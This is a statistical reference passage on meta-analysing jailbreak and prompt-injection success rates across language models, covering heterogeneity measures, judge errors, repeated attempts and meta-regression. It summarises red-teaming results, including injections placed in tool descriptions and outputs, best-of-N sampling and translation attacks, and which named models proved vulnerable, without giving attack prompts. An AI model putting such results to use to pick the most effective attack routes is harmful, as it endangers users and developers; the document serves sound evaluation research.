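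The 95% in a 95% prediction interval is an average over many meta-analyses, each with its own interval, so any one interval may contain more or less than 95% of the true effects. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that this is commonly misread. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals cover nearly all of the true effects, and a minority cover far fewer. The formula above also covers less than 95% on average when there are few studies, and they see no convincing theoretical basis for its k − 2 degrees of freedom. With three or four models, which is common in papers on jailbreaks, the interval is only a rough guide.

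### I²: how much of the variation is real?

Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson introduced I² in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002). It is the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences and not from sampling noise:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the 13 models, I² is (183 − 12)/183, or about 93%. Like τ², it is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. It can also be written as τ²/(τ² + v), where v is a typical sampling variance, here 0.15.

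I² depends on the size of the tests as well as on how much the results differ, though many readers take it as a measure of the difference alone. In the second form, v shrinks as tests get larger, so I² rises toward 100% even if τ² stays the same. With τ² = 2.2 for the 13 models, I² would be about 59% if Sakib and colleagues had run a tenth as many attempts, and over 99% if they had run ten times as many.

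Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed this by simulation in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*. They took a real meta-analysis and increased the size of its trials. The estimates of τ² stayed the same on average, while I² rose quickly to nearly 100%.

The dependence of I² on sample size matters more for language models than for drug trials, because researchers can add prompts more easily than patients. Suppose several models have true attack success rates around 30%, with a standard deviation of only two percentage points. Few users would care about such a difference. I² would be about 16% with 100 independent requests per model, 66% with 1,000, and 95% with 10,000. By the thresholds that many researchers use (25% for low, 50% for moderate and 75% for high), the same spread would count as anything from low to high.

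Higgins, who helped to invent I², and López-López advise against relying on those thresholds, which were meant only for randomised trials. The median I² for log odds ratios was 22% among meta-analyses of trials with yes-or-no outcomes in the Cochrane medical database. The median was 96.9% among 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, which combine percentages from large surveys. A list of attack success rates is more like a set of prevalence studies, so an I² above 90% is not unusual.

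Statisticians disagree about how serious a flaw this is. *IQ* (Yang, Lin and Tong, 2021) called the definition of I² "problematic or even completely wrong from the very beginning". A later version of the argument, *An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is milder. It supplements I² with a measure that compares τ² with the variation between individual patients instead of the noise in each study's average. In its example, three populations overlap almost completely. Increasing each study from 400 to 4,000 patients raises the expected I² from 50% to 91%, while the new measure stays at 0.25%.

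Higgins and López-López reply to such criticism by saying that I² is meant to depend on precision, because it measures how inconsistent the results look given their noise. To show how much the effects vary, they recommend reporting τ, preferably with a prediction interval. For attack success rates, τ is the better choice because a developer can act on a difference in log-odds or percentage points, but not on a ratio like I² that depends on the tester's budget.

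### Two models that don't fit

The prediction interval assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* emphasises. The measured effects of the 13 models fit that assumption badly. Eleven lie between −2.64 and 0.56, while the other two, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, are above 4 and fall outside the interval of −3.4 to 3.4. The interval also extends well below the lowest model, because a normal distribution is symmetric and the two high values widen it in both directions.

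Leaving out these two models changes the picture:

| | All 13 models | Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.84 to 0.87 | −1.15 to 0.07 |
| τ² | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| I² | 93% | 86% |
| Prediction interval | −3.4 to 3.4 | −2.8 to 1.7 |

For the other 11 models, the effect is −0.54 (an odds ratio of 0.58), so the tool description tends to be the safer position, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The pooled effect of 0.01 describes neither these 11 models nor the two exceptions. τ² drops by 60%, but I² falls only from 93% to 86%, so a reader who looked only at I² might conclude that little had changed.

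The two exceptions, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, also provide most of the evidence that position works in opposite directions on different models. Higgins and colleagues suggest testing for opposite directions separately, because τ² can be large even when all the effects have the same direction and differ only in size. One such test divides each effect by its standard error, squares the result, adds up the squares separately for positive and negative effects, and compares the smaller sum with a critical value. For all 13 models, the smaller sum is about 70, far above the critical value of about 13. Without the two exceptions, it is 8.4, below the critical value of about 12. The banking results alone therefore can't show that position works in opposite directions among the remaining models, though it still might, because the test often misses real reversals.

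An analysis should not drop Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 and report only the second column, because both are widely used commercial systems and their weakness to injections in tool descriptions is the finding that a security team most needs. An analyst can instead replace the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme values, or with a mixture of several groups. Higgins and colleagues discuss both options, but warn that a typical meta-analysis has too few studies to determine the shape of the distribution. Thirteen models are too few to show whether these two are rare exceptions or belong to a second group that would have more members in a larger sample. Reporting both columns and naming the models that make the difference is the practical solution.

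### Rates near 0% and 100%

A second problem is that GPT-5.4's odds ratio, about 65 in the table, depends heavily on the correction. Adding 0.1 to each count instead of 0.5 would make it about 320, so the data show only that the ratio is large.

The uncertainty in this estimate also distorts attempts to improve it. Analysts often refine one study's estimate by moving it toward the pooled mean, and they move noisier estimates further. The study's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + v_i), and the mean gets the rest. That weight is 93% for Gemini-3-Flash but only 52% for GPT-5.4, whose odds ratio falls from 65 to about 9. Most of that reduction comes from the 0.5, because the variance formula sums the reciprocals of the counts, and 1/0.5 is by far the largest.

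A binomial mixed model avoids the correction by working with the counts themselves. It assumes that the number of successes against model i follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, with log-odds of

a_i + (μ + u_i)x

where x is 0 for the tool output and 1 for the tool description. Each model has its own starting level a_i and its own effect μ + u_i, and the u_i again have variance τ². The name "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed effects, which the analyst estimates one by one, and random effects, which come from a shared distribution. Higgins and colleagues recommend using binomial likelihoods whenever the counts are available.

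A zero count needs no special treatment in such a model, but it carries limited information. No successes in 144 independent attempts would be consistent with any true rate from zero to about 2%, so the estimate for GPT-5.4 would depend partly on the assumed distribution of the u_i.

Zeros cause worse problems in an ordinary logistic regression that gives each AI model its own parameter. The best-fitting parameter for a model that never fails is minus infinity, which statisticians call separation. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in models that use tools, had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, none of which had a single harmful outcome. These three dropped out of the regression, leaving 174,928 observations from 27 models. Its coefficients therefore describe only models that sometimes fail, and not the ones whose safety most needs explaining.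 A random effect for the AI model would have kept all 30, but only by assuming that the three best belong to the same distribution as the rest.

A mixed model measures the spread between AI models only if it treats them as a random effect. Ford and colleagues and *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* both used mixed models for their jailbreak tests, but they treated prompts and human raters as random and AI models as fixed. This let them compare the four models they tested and measure how much prompts and raters varied. In the earlier study, raters varied much less than prompts, with a variance of 0.43 on the log-odds scale. Neither study estimated τ² for AI models, and four models would have been too few to estimate it well.

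Whether to treat models as fixed or random effects depends on what the researcher wants to know. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends treating the models as fixed if the researcher cares only about a specific set of them. A company choosing between four products, for example, cares only about those four. A researcher who wants to know how an attack will perform on models in general needs random effects and many more than four models.

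### Attempts that aren't independent

The worked example wrongly treats all attempts as unrelated. Sakib and colleagues ran each combination of user task and attacker's goal in both positions. If a combination that succeeds in one position also tends to succeed in the other, the comparison is more precise than the standard errors in the table suggest. But within each position, many attempts share a user task or an attacker's goal, so 144 attempts contain less information than 144 unrelated ones would, which makes the comparison less precise. The published table gives only totals, so a reader can't work out which effect is larger.

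The estimate of τ² hardly changes if the sampling variances are wrong by a factor of two. Doubling every sampling variance halves Q to about 92 but lowers τ² only from 2.2 to 2.1. Halving every sampling variance doubles Q to about 367 and raises τ² to 2.3. The estimate is stable because the differences between these models are so large. In a test where models differ by only a few points, the same mistake could produce all of the estimated τ² or reduce it to zero.

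The 13 models are not independent, since five come from OpenAI, three from Mistral and two from Qwen. If models from one developer tend to respond alike, the confidence interval for the mean is too narrow.

### Splitting the variance between models and attacks

So far each model has had a single result. Most tests try several attacks on several models, and then an analyst can ask how much of the variation belongs to the models, how much to the attacks and how much to particular combinations of the two. When every model faces every attack, statisticians call the design crossed. The log-odds of success for attack j on model i are

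μ + m_i + a_j + c_ij

where m_i is the general weakness of the model, a_j is the general strength of the attack, and c_ij is the extra success or failure of that attack on that model. Each term has its own variance. A large variance for m_i means that some models are weaker across the board, and a large variance for a_j means that some attacks are stronger against everyone. A large variance for c_ij means that the order of the models changes from attack to attack.

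The invented table of four models and three attacks from the start of this reference shows how the split works in percentage points. Model B's success rate under role-play was 60%. B's own average, the role-play average and the grand average were all 30%, so with no interaction B's rate under role-play would also have been 30%, which makes c_ij for this cell 30 points. Squaring c_ij for each of the 12 cells and adding the squares gives 3,700. Dividing by 6, the number of cells free to vary once the averages are fixed, gives a variance of 617. With 100 requests per cell, only about 16 of that would be sampling noise.

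The four models' averages were 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%, and their variance is 267 (dividing by three, as is usual for a sample). But each average covers only three attacks, so the 267 includes a third of the variance of 617, or 206. That leaves 61 for general weakness. The same subtraction for the attacks gives a negative number, so there is no sign that any attack is stronger in general. Most of the spread in the models' averages therefore comes from which three attacks the testers happened to choose, even though models A and D are 40 points apart.

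The reliability of the ranking is 61 divided by 267, or 0.23. This estimates the share of the variance between the models' averages that would carry over to a new set of attacks of the same kind. With 30 attacks instead of three, the reliability would be about 0.75. Adding more requests to each of the three attacks would barely raise it, because sampling noise isn't the main source of error.

Real safety tests can have reliability just as low. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work into steps). The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, not attacks. The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the combined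 score is unreliable or quite reliable. The averages also hid opposite effects. On the same flattery questions, one scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 perform 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 perform 18.8 points better.

Separating the interaction from noise requires more than one attempt per combination. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten language models rate more than 100,000 words five times each for qualities such as emotional tone, and split the variance in the same way. On average, 32.1% of the variance came from differences between words that the models agreed on, and 16.9% came from how individual models reacted to particular words. The second share ranged from 4.8% to 34.0% depending on the quality. Such interactions therefore also occur outside attacks, and their size on one task is a poor guide to their size on another.

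*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fitted a binomial mixed model to 20,812 simulated attack attempts on five models, with random effects for the target model, the prompt template and the type of risk. The variance of the predicted results was 0.228 without random effects. Adding the target model raised it to 0.293, while adding the template and type of risk instead raised it only to 0.243. All the effects together accounted for about 10% of the variation between individual attempts. Low figures are normal for yes-or-no outcomes, because even someone who knows that an attack works exactly 30% of the time can't predict which attempts will succeed. The analysis had no random effect for combinations of model and template, so it couldn't show whether different templates work on different models.

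The results of Sakib and colleagues do allow that comparison for the injection's position. Applying the arithmetic from the invented table to each model's average over the four suites gives a variance of 423 for combinations of model and position, including noise. That alone would give the 13 models' overall averages a variance of about 212, but their actual variance is only 168. The estimated variance is therefore zero for general weakness, and it is also zero for a general effect of position. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the variance for combinations falls to 135 and the estimate for general weakness rises to 88. The other 11 models do differ in overall resistance, but including these two hides the difference.

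## How much of the spread comes from the way success is measured?

τ² and I² count all variation beyond sampling noise as differences between models. Some of that variation comes from the test instead, for example because one model faced more attempts than another or the judge misread one model's answers more often.

Nguyen and colleagues give an idea of how large this effect can be by scoring eight attacks on three models in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score. The third method uses the Qwen3 model as a judge with written criteria, and its results appeared earlier. The table shows each model's average over the eight attacks. The last column gives the standard deviation of the three averages after conversion to log-odds.

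| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna | Mean | Spread (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 68.3% | 1.05 |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 with criteria | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 26.8% | 1.04 |

The judge accounts for 70% of the variation among these nine averages, measured as squared deviations from the overall mean in percentage points. The model accounts for 24%, and particular combinations of judge and model for 5%. A reader who took Llama 2's rate from a paper that used keyword matching (45%) and Vicuna's from one that used the classifier (28%) would conclude that Llama 2 is easier to attack, although Vicuna has the higher attack success rate under all three judges.

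Using one judge for every model prevents that mistake, but the size of the spread still depends on the judge. The variance between the three models is nearly seven times as large with keyword matching as with the classifier.

### What does a rate estimate?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that extends beyond the test, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. Three choices define that quantity: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals behind the requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. In practice, testers use a judge as a proxy for the criteria and a list of requests as a proxy for the distribution.

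They argue that two attack success rates are comparable if the rates meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its own estimand.

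A list of requests can fail the second condition before any attack begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published benchmark. Only one clearly violated the OpenAI policy in question, seven were borderline, and two did not violate it. On a list like this, a model that answers ordinary questions gets a high attack success rate, and an overcautious model gets a low one.

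### How the number of attempts changes the gaps

Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study compared two success rates on Llama 2 that were measured differently: 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The study's jailbreak, which varies the settings for generating text, generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The rival method generated only one. If each response had just a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

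Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings themselves mattered by sending 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. Temperature, one of the settings, controls how randomly the model chooses words. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

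The two rates behave differently because a higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes cancel out in the average for a single response, but over 49 tries, a small chance per try becomes a large chance of at least one success. On the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, even the single-response rate rose noticeably with temperature. The gap between the two models therefore depends on temperature, which many papers treat as a minor detail.

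Two models with the same average success rate for a single attempt can differ widely after many attempts. Suppose that average is 2% for both models. Every request has a 2% chance on model A, while on model B 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 attempts per request, the attack success rate is 64% on model A and still 2% on model B. The formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^K, applies to individual requests, not to a model's average.

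*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, to describe how the chance of success varies between requests. The share of requests that withstand N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), so α determines how fast the success rate climbs. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the ranking of attacks at one attempt reversed with more attempts. Real attempts can also depend on one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, fresh variants and attacks that learn from each refusal produce different curves of success rate against number of attempts, so the curve depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

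Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, which meant fewer than before for rewriting and more for fiction, rewriting fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

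Similar benchmark names can hide such differences. *SecOPD* (2026) tested a defence against one fixed attack on AgentDojo's 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. The developer's report on a small model, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), gives results for Siren AgentDojo, which also has 949 scenarios. But in Siren AgentDojo the attacker is another model, which has up to six attempts and can revise its injection after each failure. The two sets of results therefore aren't directly comparable.

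The measured success rate also depends on how a test combines repeated attempts at the same request. Most tests count the attack as successful if any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rule that requires every attempt to work, which measures how reliable the attack is. If five independent attempts each have a 50% chance of working, the success rate is about 97% under the first rule and 3% under the second.

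### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

If a judge catches a share s of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, a model with a true success rate of α will have an average measured rate of

sα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two models each have a true attack success rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks on each. It wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks on the first model as successes and 15% on the second, perhaps because the second often discusses a request at length before declining. The first model's measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 19.6%. The second's is 0.9 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 30%.

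Testing more requests makes this mistake harder to notice. With 100 requests per model, the 10.4-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and a careful analyst would attribute it to chance. With 1,000, it is more than five standard errors, and the same analyst would report a real difference.

A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still make one look easier to attack. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It misses more successes on one model and counts more failures as successes on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a published case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

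In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four automated judges on 596 responses, each already labelled by three people. The people considered about 45% of the responses harmful. Gao's figures imply an attack success rate of 53% with a classifier built for judging such responses, and rates of 36%, 8% and 3% with three small general-purpose models. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have made them more accurate.

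These errors matter more because they differ between the tested models. The best evidence for this is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which reports 6,642 human labels for responses from four attacked models. It compares the labels with the verdicts of four automated judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. On answers to undisguised harmful requests, the classifier that did best in Gao's test was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On average across the judges, smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge.

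The same classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so their sample left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Their accuracy figures therefore describe difficult cases, not a whole test. For the same reason, the figures don't measure how many real successes the first judge missed, or whether it missed more on some models than on others.

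Both papers suggest correcting a measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that are right. But precision measured on one model can't be used to correct another model's rate, because it depends on how often attacks on the model really succeed. In Gao's test, the classifier had a precision of 83.5% and wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If it made errors at the same rates on a model with a true success rate of 5%, the measured rate would be about 20%, and the corrected rate would still be about 17%.

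A better correction uses the two error rates separately. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them from a small set of human-labelled responses. Rearranging the formula above gives a true rate of (measured rate − f)/(s − f), which recovers 20% for both models in the first example. This works only if the analyst estimates f separately for each model, because pooling the labels would hide how f differs between models.

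### One attack, three success rates

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the success counts differed most for an attack that translates the request into languages that are rare in training data. Of the 150 cases across the three models, keyword matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), the trained classifier 94 (62.7%), and the Qwen3 judge 4 (2.7%). Among the eight attacks, this one ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge.

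Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. The Qwen3 judge checks for a specific and convincing answer, so the judges were partly measuring different things.

No judge was consistently the strictest. The fiction attack had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge. The judges also didn't always assess the same responses. When an attack produced several, the classifier received only one, selected by a separate scoring model, while the other two judges considered all of them.

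Nguyen and colleagues state several limits. They tested three small models on 50 requests and did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary between runs. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and two of the attacks used the same Qwen3 model to write or select prompts. The reversals they found also concern attacks rather than models.

Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to record a false success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if the model never complies. Repetition also widens small differences in the judge's error rate between models. If two models never comply, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's, their measured success rates after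 100 attempts per request will be about 10% and 63%.

Something like this may have happened in the earlier example, where Llama 2 received each plain request 100 times. The Qwen3 judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests, the classifier for 80%, and keyword matching for all of them. A rough manual check put the figure at about 42%. Some of the responses marked as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem with an attack that samples many varied prompts. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of all the attacks before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

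### What zero successes can show

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Sakib and colleagues made 144 unsuccessful attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool outputs in the banking suite, so the rule gives the limit of about 2% mentioned earlier.

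That limit assumes independent attempts, but many of the 144 share a user task or an attacker's goal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction for this, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 16 and a correlation of 0.1, the 144 attempts would be worth about 58 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 5%. Neither limit applies to other routes of attack, such as the tool descriptions through which GPT-5.4 was vulnerable.

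Kaur also calculates how often a test would miss a problem altogether. With 520 independent requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, a model with a true rate of 1% would almost never score zero. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would score zero 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time. Such a test can therefore rule out common failures, but the last two models would both score zero more than half the time, even though their true rates differ by a factor of ten. That difference is 2.3 in log-odds, which is larger than the estimated τ for the 13 models in the banking suite. Ruling out a true rate of 0.1% at the usual 5% level takes almost 3,000 requests.

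The attack matters as much as the number of requests. Kaur compares how often an attack would succeed on an unsafe model and on an acceptably safe one. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur admits that the rate for safe models is especially hard to estimate. But the calculation shows why a success rate of zero is weak evidence of resistance when the attack works on hardly any model.

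When a drug has no reported side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on AgentDojo with the default instructions. This zero was misleading, because the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions to seek more details. The experimenters then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that its caution about incomplete requests would not be mistaken for resistance to attack.

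### Noise or a false moderator?

A moderator is a property of models, such as size, that correlates with the attack success rate. If measurement error varies between models and happens to correlate with a property like size, that property can wrongly appear to be a moderator.

Sampling noise and a judge's occasional mistakes don't consistently make identical models look different as long as they are unrelated to the model, and their effect shrinks as the tests grow. A judge that errs at the same rates on every model doesn't either, but it can hide real differences. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, true rates of 10% and 50% appear as 13.5% and 47.5%, still a clear gap. But true rates of 0.1% and 1% appear as 5.1% and 5.9%, so a tenfold difference between two very safe models almost disappears.

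Judge errors are more misleading when they vary with a property of the model, such as its size. Suppose ten models all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of the successes on each. It wrongly counts 8% of failures as successes on the five smallest models and 3% on the five largest. The measured rate would then average 16.2% for the small models and 11.7% for the large ones. With 1,000 independent requests per model, that gap is more than six standard errors, and larger models would wrongly appear more resistant in a regression. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same error on each new small model. Schwinn and colleagues' finding about smaller models suggests that this could happen, though the difference they found was slight and they tested only four models.

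A strict definition of success can mislead in the opposite direction. AgentDojo's own check requires the agent to carry out the attacker's action with the right details. *Render Before Reading* also reports a relaxed version that counts attempts with wrong or missing details. Under the strict check, a weak model that tries to obey the attacker but fills in the wrong account number counts as having resisted. If less capable models make such mistakes more often, more capable models will look more vulnerable by comparison. A check can also miss cases where a more capable model does what the attacker wanted. Sakib and colleagues had to correct three of the banking checks because agents had achieved the attacker's goal by a route that the checks didn't cover.

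Differences in the number of attempts or the choice of judge can make an unrelated model trait seem to predict attack success, mainly when an analyst combines results from different papers. For example, if newer models tend to be tested with more attempts, release date will seem to predict vulnerability. Testing every model the same way removes this problem, but the judge can still make errors that depend on a model's style of answer.

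Measuring those errors requires human labels for a sample of every model's responses. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this for four versions of an attack. A person labelled 250 responses and agreed with the automated judge on 80% of them. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have moved the four success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points without reversing any of the main comparisons. The gap between two versions could still change by more than ten points, so a judge this accurate is only good enough to study large differences.

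## How can one test whether a model property explains the spread?

Analysts usually test a possible moderator, such as size, with meta-regression, which fits a line through the models' results. It extends the random-effects model by replacing the single mean μ with a prediction that depends on the property:

y_i = β0 + β1x_i + u_i + e_i

y_i is model i's result in log-odds and x_i is its value for the property. β0 is the predicted result when x_i is zero, and β1 is the change in that prediction when x_i rises by one. u_i is now the distance between model i's true result and the line, and e_i is sampling noise, as before.

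Models differ in size by factors of a thousand, so a sensible x_i for size is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters (the model's weights). β1 is then the change in log-odds for a tenfold increase in size, which multiplies the odds by e^β1. If β1 is −1, an attack's odds of success against a model ten times larger are 0.37 times as high, so a success rate of 50% falls to 27%, and one of 10% falls to 4%. For a yes-or-no property, x_i is 1 or 0. A label with several values, such as the developer, needs a separate x for every value except one.

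### A line through ten models

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 12 models the same 400 harmful requests, each wrapped in a published jailbreak prompt. Ten of the models have public parameter counts. Pal doesn't fit a meta-regression, but the published success rates are enough to fit one.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Where it ran | Success rate | Rate predicted from size |
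|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | Locally | 70.8% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | Locally | 65.6% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | Locally | 65.2% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | Locally | 53.8% | 52% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | Locally | 25.4% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | Locally | 51.2% | 43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | Hosted | 41.0% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | Hosted | 17.4% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | Hosted | 12.6% | 22% |
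| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | Hosted | 12.0% | 10% |

The first step is to measure the spread without the moderator. The ten log-odds have a variance of 1.22. Sampling noise accounts for only 0.014 of this, so τ² is about 1.2.

The second step is to fit the line. Its slope is −0.98 (95% interval −1.41 to −0.55), so each tenfold increase in size is associated with odds of success 0.38 times as high. The noise is so small here that all ten models get nearly equal weight.

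The last step is to measure the spread around the line. The squared distances from the line add up to 2.49. Dividing by eight (ten results minus the two numbers that define the line) and subtracting the noise leaves a τ² of 0.30. The share explained is

1 − τ²(with moderator)/τ²(without moderator) = 1 − 0.30/1.2 = 75%

The u_i account for the remaining 25%. The line predicts a success rate of 49% for Phi-3.5-mini, whose actual rate was 25%, and 25% for Mixtral, whose actual rate was 41%.

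Leaving u_i out of the equation would mean assuming that size explains every real difference between the models. The standard error of the slope would shrink from 0.19 to 0.04, which is far too small given how badly the line fits those two. Haghnejad and Farahati advise against omitting u_i because doing so produces too many false positives when any unexplained difference remains.

### How much does a meaningless property explain?

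*Meta-regression in Stata* (Harbord and Higgins, 2008) illustrates the share of variance explained with 28 trials of treatments that lower cholesterol. The reduction in cholesterol explained 69% of the variance between the trials' effects on heart disease. In a second example, five properties of ten trials of exercise for depression explained 100%, leaving an estimated τ² of zero. Yet only one of the five coefficients had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The model fitted six coefficients, including a constant, to only ten results, so a near-perfect fit is weak evidence that these properties matter.

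Harbord and Higgins describe their measure as a kind of adjusted R². Like adjusted R² in ordinary regression, it corrects for chance, and it is negative when a property explains less than chance would. A raw R² compares the squared distances before and after without this correction, and it always rises when the analyst adds a property.

The difference matters most for labels with many values. If every model had its own label, the labels would "explain" everything. With g labels and k models, meaningless labels have an average raw R² of

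(g − 1)/(k − 1)

If 21 models come from eight developers, the developer labels would explain 7/20, or 35%, of the spread on average even if developer had no real effect. In one dataset out of twenty, they would explain more than 60%. The adjusted measure would average about zero, but it varies so much that it would exceed 39% one time in twenty. An analyst therefore needs to compare the result with what random labels would give, not with zero.

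### 126 software agents as 126 studies

The most thorough use of these methods on AI systems concerns agent behaviour, not attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, collected public records of 64,380 attempts by AI agents to fix real bugs in Python software. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and workflow.

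Ma and colleagues treated each configuration as a study whose result was the strength of the link between a feature of the agent's behaviour and success at the task. They had enough data for 13 features in 119 of the configurations. Shorter attempts succeeded more often in 111 configurations and less often in four, though the strength of the link varied a great deal (I² was 91%). A lower error rate went with more success in 47 configurations and less success in 48, so the average effect was close to zero.

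They then ran two meta-regressions for each feature, one with the framework as the moderator and one with the model family. The framework explained 64.3% of the variance between configurations in the number of turns an agent took, while the model family explained 10.0%.

These two percentages are not directly comparable, because there were 43 frameworks and far fewer model families. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels, the shuffled labels still explained 33% of the variation on average, and one shuffle in twenty reached about 45%. An uncorrected R² would average almost the same by chance, 42/118 or 36%, so their measure seems to include little or no correction for chance. The usual correction, (0.643 − 0.356)/(1 − 0.356), lowers the share of variation in the number of turns explained by framework from 64.3% to about 45%.

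That is still well above the model family's share, so the main result holds. But for six of the 13 features, the framework did no better than random labels. One of these was the proportion of actions spent exploring the code. The framework explained 34.7% there, about what random labels would explain, so its lead over the family's 16.1% doesn't show that the framework matters more.

A second problem is that developers submit the pairs of framework and model family they expect to do well. Only 9.3% of the possible pairs appear in the data, and 36 of 44 frameworks (the paper's count varies by one) appear with a single family. When a framework appears with only one family, regression can't separate the framework's effect on the results from the family's.

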